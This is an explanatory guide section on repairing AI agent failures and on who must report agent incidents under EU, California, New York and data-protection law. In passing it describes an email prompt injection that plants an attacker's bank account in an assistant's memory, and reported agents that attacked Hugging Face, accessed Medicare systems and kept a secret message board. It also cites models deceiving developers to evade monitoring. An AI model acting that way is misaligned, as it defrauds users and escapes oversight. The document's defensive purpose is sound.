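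AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. AIR's checks made safe household and browser tasks take 40% to 44% longer. Detecting an incident took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repairing it took another 11 to 26 seconds. AIR checks only after an action, so it couldn't have saved PocketOS's database from a single deletion command. PocketOS would still have needed a separate backup.

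AIR is also weak when an attacker controls the agent, because the same agent judges whether an incident has happened and carries out the repair. Some repairs destroy evidence. For instance, one example rule has the agent delete a phishing email, which investigators would want to keep. AIR therefore seems best suited to ordinary mistakes with known repairs, with the records stored elsewhere.

### Which repairs do people prefer?

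An agent can often repair damage in several ways. After installing a malicious update, for example, it could disconnect the computer, remove the update, restore a backup or erase the disk and start again. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people choose between such plans.

They first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans and explain their choices. The answers yielded eight criteria:

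- how thoroughly the plan deals with the harm
- whether it stays focused on the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone can carry it out
- whether it prevents a repeat
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it keeps people informed
- how far it respects the user's choices

The researchers then collected judgments from 230 people on 1,130 pairs of plans. Participants tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. For mental health support, they gave more weight to communication and the user's choices.

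People often disagreed, though. Two people judged each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each person chose either plan half the time, they agreed on about 57.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A company should therefore decide its own priorities in advance, especially when a quick repair might leave some damage in place.

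Li and colleagues built BackBench, which tests agents on 50 repair tasks on a virtual Linux computer. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of employee data in a public Slack channel. A good repair involves deleting the message, checking who has access, sharing the file in the right channel and telling the people affected.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 either made a repair directly or wrote ten plans, from which another model chose one. When a small model trained on the human judgments chose the plan, evaluators preferred the resulting repair to Claude's direct repair about 67% of the time. When GPT-4.1 chose using the eight criteria, they preferred it 61% of the time. These are gains of 120 and 75 points on the researchers' chess-style rating scale.

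So choosing between plans improves repairs, but these scores measure preference rather than how much damage the agent removed. In the tests, the agent was also told that harm had occurred, but a deployed agent may not detect it. In the Slack example, even the preferred repair can't recover data that a colleague has already copied.

### Removing a corrupted memory

A fast, narrow repair is especially risky when the problem is in an agent's memory. Suppose an email tricks the office assistant into saving an attacker's bank account number as a supplier's. The assistant later copies the number into a summary, a payment template and a message to another agent. If staff delete only the original note, the three copies can still lead to payments to the attacker.

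Chen and colleagues, whose October 2026 survey covers 683 papers on agents that learn from experience, recommend quarantining a bad memory before deleting it. The agent can no longer use the quarantined memory, but investigators can still see where it came from. They then trace everything derived from it, including summaries, search indexes, learned skills, permissions and documents outside the agent.

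After the repair, staff should test whether the attack still affects the assistant. In the false bank account example, they could switch off real payments, start a new session, and ask the assistant to prepare a payment to that supplier. Their report should list the places they checked and any they couldn't, such as a copy held by another company.

Finding every derived item is hard. If there are five, and staff have an independent 90% chance of finding each, they have about a 59% chance of finding them all. Restoring the agent's whole memory to its state before the email avoids some of this searching, but it also removes useful memories saved since and doesn't correct copies outside the agent.

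The survey found little research on repairing derived items or on what happens once an agent starts learning again. Most defences it reviewed screen memories, restrict their use or block actions. SafeEvolve comes closer to repair by retiring unsafe skills. The agents tested didn't retrieve the retired skills again, but the tests didn't cover everything derived from those skills.

### Before switching the agent on again

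The person approving a restart needs evidence that the old failure can't simply resume:

- Staff have copied the evidence and removed queued jobs, scheduled tasks, sub-agents and unauthorised accounts. A job queued before the stop could otherwise run as soon as the agent's access returns.
- The agent has new credentials with only the permissions it needs, and staff have replaced any other passwords or keys it could have read.
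- Someone has compared the restored data with independent records, such as bank statements, and settled any payments whose outcome was unknown.
- Staff have restored a backup as a test and opened the files. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway customer reported in July 2026 that a deleted volume had reattached but its contents were still unreadable.
- The agent has passed the repeated tests that the firm's plan requires, and new guardrails still let it complete ordinary work.
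- The stop control works while the agent is busy, and it also stops sub-agents and scheduled jobs.

The firm can then restart the assistant with read-only access and restore other permissions one at a time. If the failure involved memory, staff should repeat the tests after the assistant has been learning again for a while, because a corrupted entry can have a delayed effect.

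## Who must be told about an agent incident, and how soon?

As of December 2026, AI law doesn't require most companies to report an agent's failure. Its reporting rules apply mainly to developers of the most powerful models, and only when the harm is serious. But data-breach and cybersecurity laws apply to many more companies, and some require a first notice within 24 or 72 hours.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
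|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority or the EU's AI Office | Set by national law, or €15 million or 3% of turnover if the AI Office is in charge | Formally yes, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
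| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Yes |
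| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Any organisation that decides how personal data is used | Loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data | 72 hours for the authority, and "without undue delay" for people at high risk | Data protection authority and the people affected | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Yes |
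| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | Companies in essential and important sectors | Significant security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National cyber response team or authority | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential companies | Yes, through national laws |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 binds the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it has certain uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is a safety component of certain products. An assistant that sorts invoices normally isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants may be.

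The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the article seems to have no systems to cover until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force a week before that date, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus doesn't postpone Article 73 itself, so the gap in coverage is inferred from these dates rather than from an express exemption.

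Some agents will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the rules start, the rules will cover it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives software updates and modified log files as examples of such changes. A provider that wants to install a fix quickly therefore has a reason to report quickly.

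### The most powerful general-purpose models

Article 55 sets no number of days, but developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets these deadlines:

| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
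| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

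The deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a five-day limit would have ended on 25 July. But the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the Medicare access wouldn't have counted. A developer could in theory delay its deadline by not looking for incidents, which is presumably why the Code also requires signatories to check media reports, research papers and incident databases.

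### California and New York

SB 53 has covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations since January 2026. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
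- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face probably didn't require a report, because it caused no known injuries or damage on that scale. It would have required one only if the agents' secret message board amounted to deceiving OpenAI and showed a higher catastrophic risk.

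Every frontier developer must report such incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). But the penalty in the California Legislature's *CA SB53* applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law will give large developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's usual 15 days, so a developer that operates in both states will in practice have to plan for the shorter deadline.

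### Data-breach law

If the office assistant discloses customer records, the GDPR applies whatever the cause, whether a user jailbroke the assistant, an email misled it or it chose the wrong address. Deleting the only copy of the records can also be a breach, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental loss.

The organisation that decides why and how to use the data must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can supply missing details later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a notice only for high-risk breaches. A company should check whether that change has taken effect, but planning for 72 hours will meet either deadline. A report under the AI Act doesn't replace this notice, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting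 Deployer Guide* points out.

US states have their own breach laws. California and New York, for example, generally give companies 30 days to tell affected residents.

### What the rules miss

None of the AI laws in the table requires a developer to report a jailbreak merely because it works. If someone found a universal jailbreak for a leading model, the developer would not have to report it until serious harm followed. Anthropic's promise to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks is voluntary.

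Near misses are also largely exempt from reporting. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers include data on them only when they report a serious incident that seems connected. NIS2 is broader, because it covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption. If an agent gained control of a power company's network but staff stopped it in time, the power company might have to report the incident, but the agent's developer might not.

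Even when an agent causes harm, it can be unclear whether Article 73 applies. The Commission's draft limits reports to cases involving a system's intended purpose or "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but doesn't specify whether a jailbreak is foreseeable. It probably should count, since testers keep finding jailbreaks in leading models. The draft would also exclude small infringements of fundamental rights, so an agent that wrongly rejected one job applicant wouldn't trigger a report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already noted that the threshold for seriousness is hard to apply consistently.

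The AI laws also require reports to governments, not victims, which matters most when an agent affects an organisation in another country. Article 73 reports go to the authority of the EU country where the incident occurred, and SB 53 reports go to California. Neither law would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, which learned of the Medicare access 83 days after it happened. An organisation abroad may therefore depend on the developer's goodwill, its own country's laws or a government that passes the warning on.

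Deployers often discover a failure before the developer does. Under the AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system will have to tell the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets in its draft as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer has to take over the provider's duties. For critical infrastructure, a deployer that took the full 24 hours for each step would reach the two-day deadline before starting its own report, so it should contact the provider at once and begin drafting. The deployer's duty to notify has been postponed to December 2027 and will never cover ordinary office agents, so for now the contract has to require this notice.

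### An example: customer records sent to a stranger

Suppose the engineering firm is in the EU, and its office assistant emails a spreadsheet to a stranger on a Friday evening. The file contains the names, addresses and bank details of 800 private customers. An employee discovers the email at 10 am on Monday and confirms what was in the file.

| Who | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | By 10 am on Thursday | Required, because bank details in a stranger's hands create a risk of fraud |
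| The 800 customers | As soon as possible, with no fixed number of hours | Required if the risk to them is high, which it probably is here |
| Another company, if the firm was handling the records on its behalf | As soon as possible | That company then has to notify the authority and the customers |
| National cyber response team | Warning by 10 am on Tuesday and fuller notice by 10 am on Thursday | Only if NIS2 covers the firm and the incident is significant |
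| The model's developer | The same day | A contract may require it, and the developer may hold logs that will expire |
| The firm's insurer | As the policy requires | Late notice could put the firm's claim at risk |
| AI market surveillance authority | No notice | The assistant isn't high-risk, and the classification rules don't apply yet |

The firm should also ask the stranger to delete the file and confirm the deletion in writing. A credible confirmation may reduce the risk to customers, but the firm can't verify that no copy exists.

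The developer would have to make its own assessment. If its model has systemic risk, it would report the fault to the AI Office only if it caused a serious incident. One misdirected spreadsheet probably wouldn't count as one, though the same fault at hundreds of companies might.

### Who bears the loss?

Harmed customers will usually claim against the deployer, because that is the company they dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about a chatbot, so it is only a rough guide to how courts will treat agents. California's AB 316 also bars developers and deployers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

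Under the GDPR, the 800 customers could seek compensation from the engineering firm, which would be liable unless it proved that it was in no way responsible. A supplier that processes data for the firm is liable only if it broke its own legal duties or did not follow the firm's instructions.

Consumers will also find it easier to claim against developers directly. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. Companies can't use the directive to recover their business losses.

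The deployer can try to recover its loss from the developer, but standard business terms commonly cap the developer's liability at about what the deployer paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a deployer that paid €6,000 and lost €200,000 would have to bear or insure the other €194,000. It could also sue a user who deliberately jailbroke the assistant, but an intruder may be impossible to identify and an employee may be unable to pay.

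### Early notice on incomplete facts

Legislators disagree about how quickly developers should report incidents. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have given them 72 hours. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes that deadline as aggressive.

Early notice matters mainly because other people may be able to limit the harm. A victim can change stolen passwords before it knows why the agent attacked. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need early alerts so they can intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. Evidence held by other companies may also expire while the developer investigates.

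But early information is often wrong. A company may name the wrong victim or cause alarm over a harmless test. Officials may also overreact, as Anthropic thought they did when they imposed export controls on Fable 5. An early report can also expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it, and it takes time from the people trying to stop the agent.

Authorities might also receive too many reports, which is a reason the Commission's draft gives for limiting reporting to serious incidents. The burden may be manageable if first notices are short. If an authority received 10,000 notices a year and spent half an hour on each, it would need 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees. Investigating an incident would take far longer, but most incidents might not need investigation.

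Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. Under the Code, reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether this will hold in practice.

These objections are much stronger against an early public announcement than against a private warning to the victim. That warning can be brief, covering which system the agent reached and when, what it may have read or changed, whether the flaw is still open, which of these points are unconfirmed, and whom to call.
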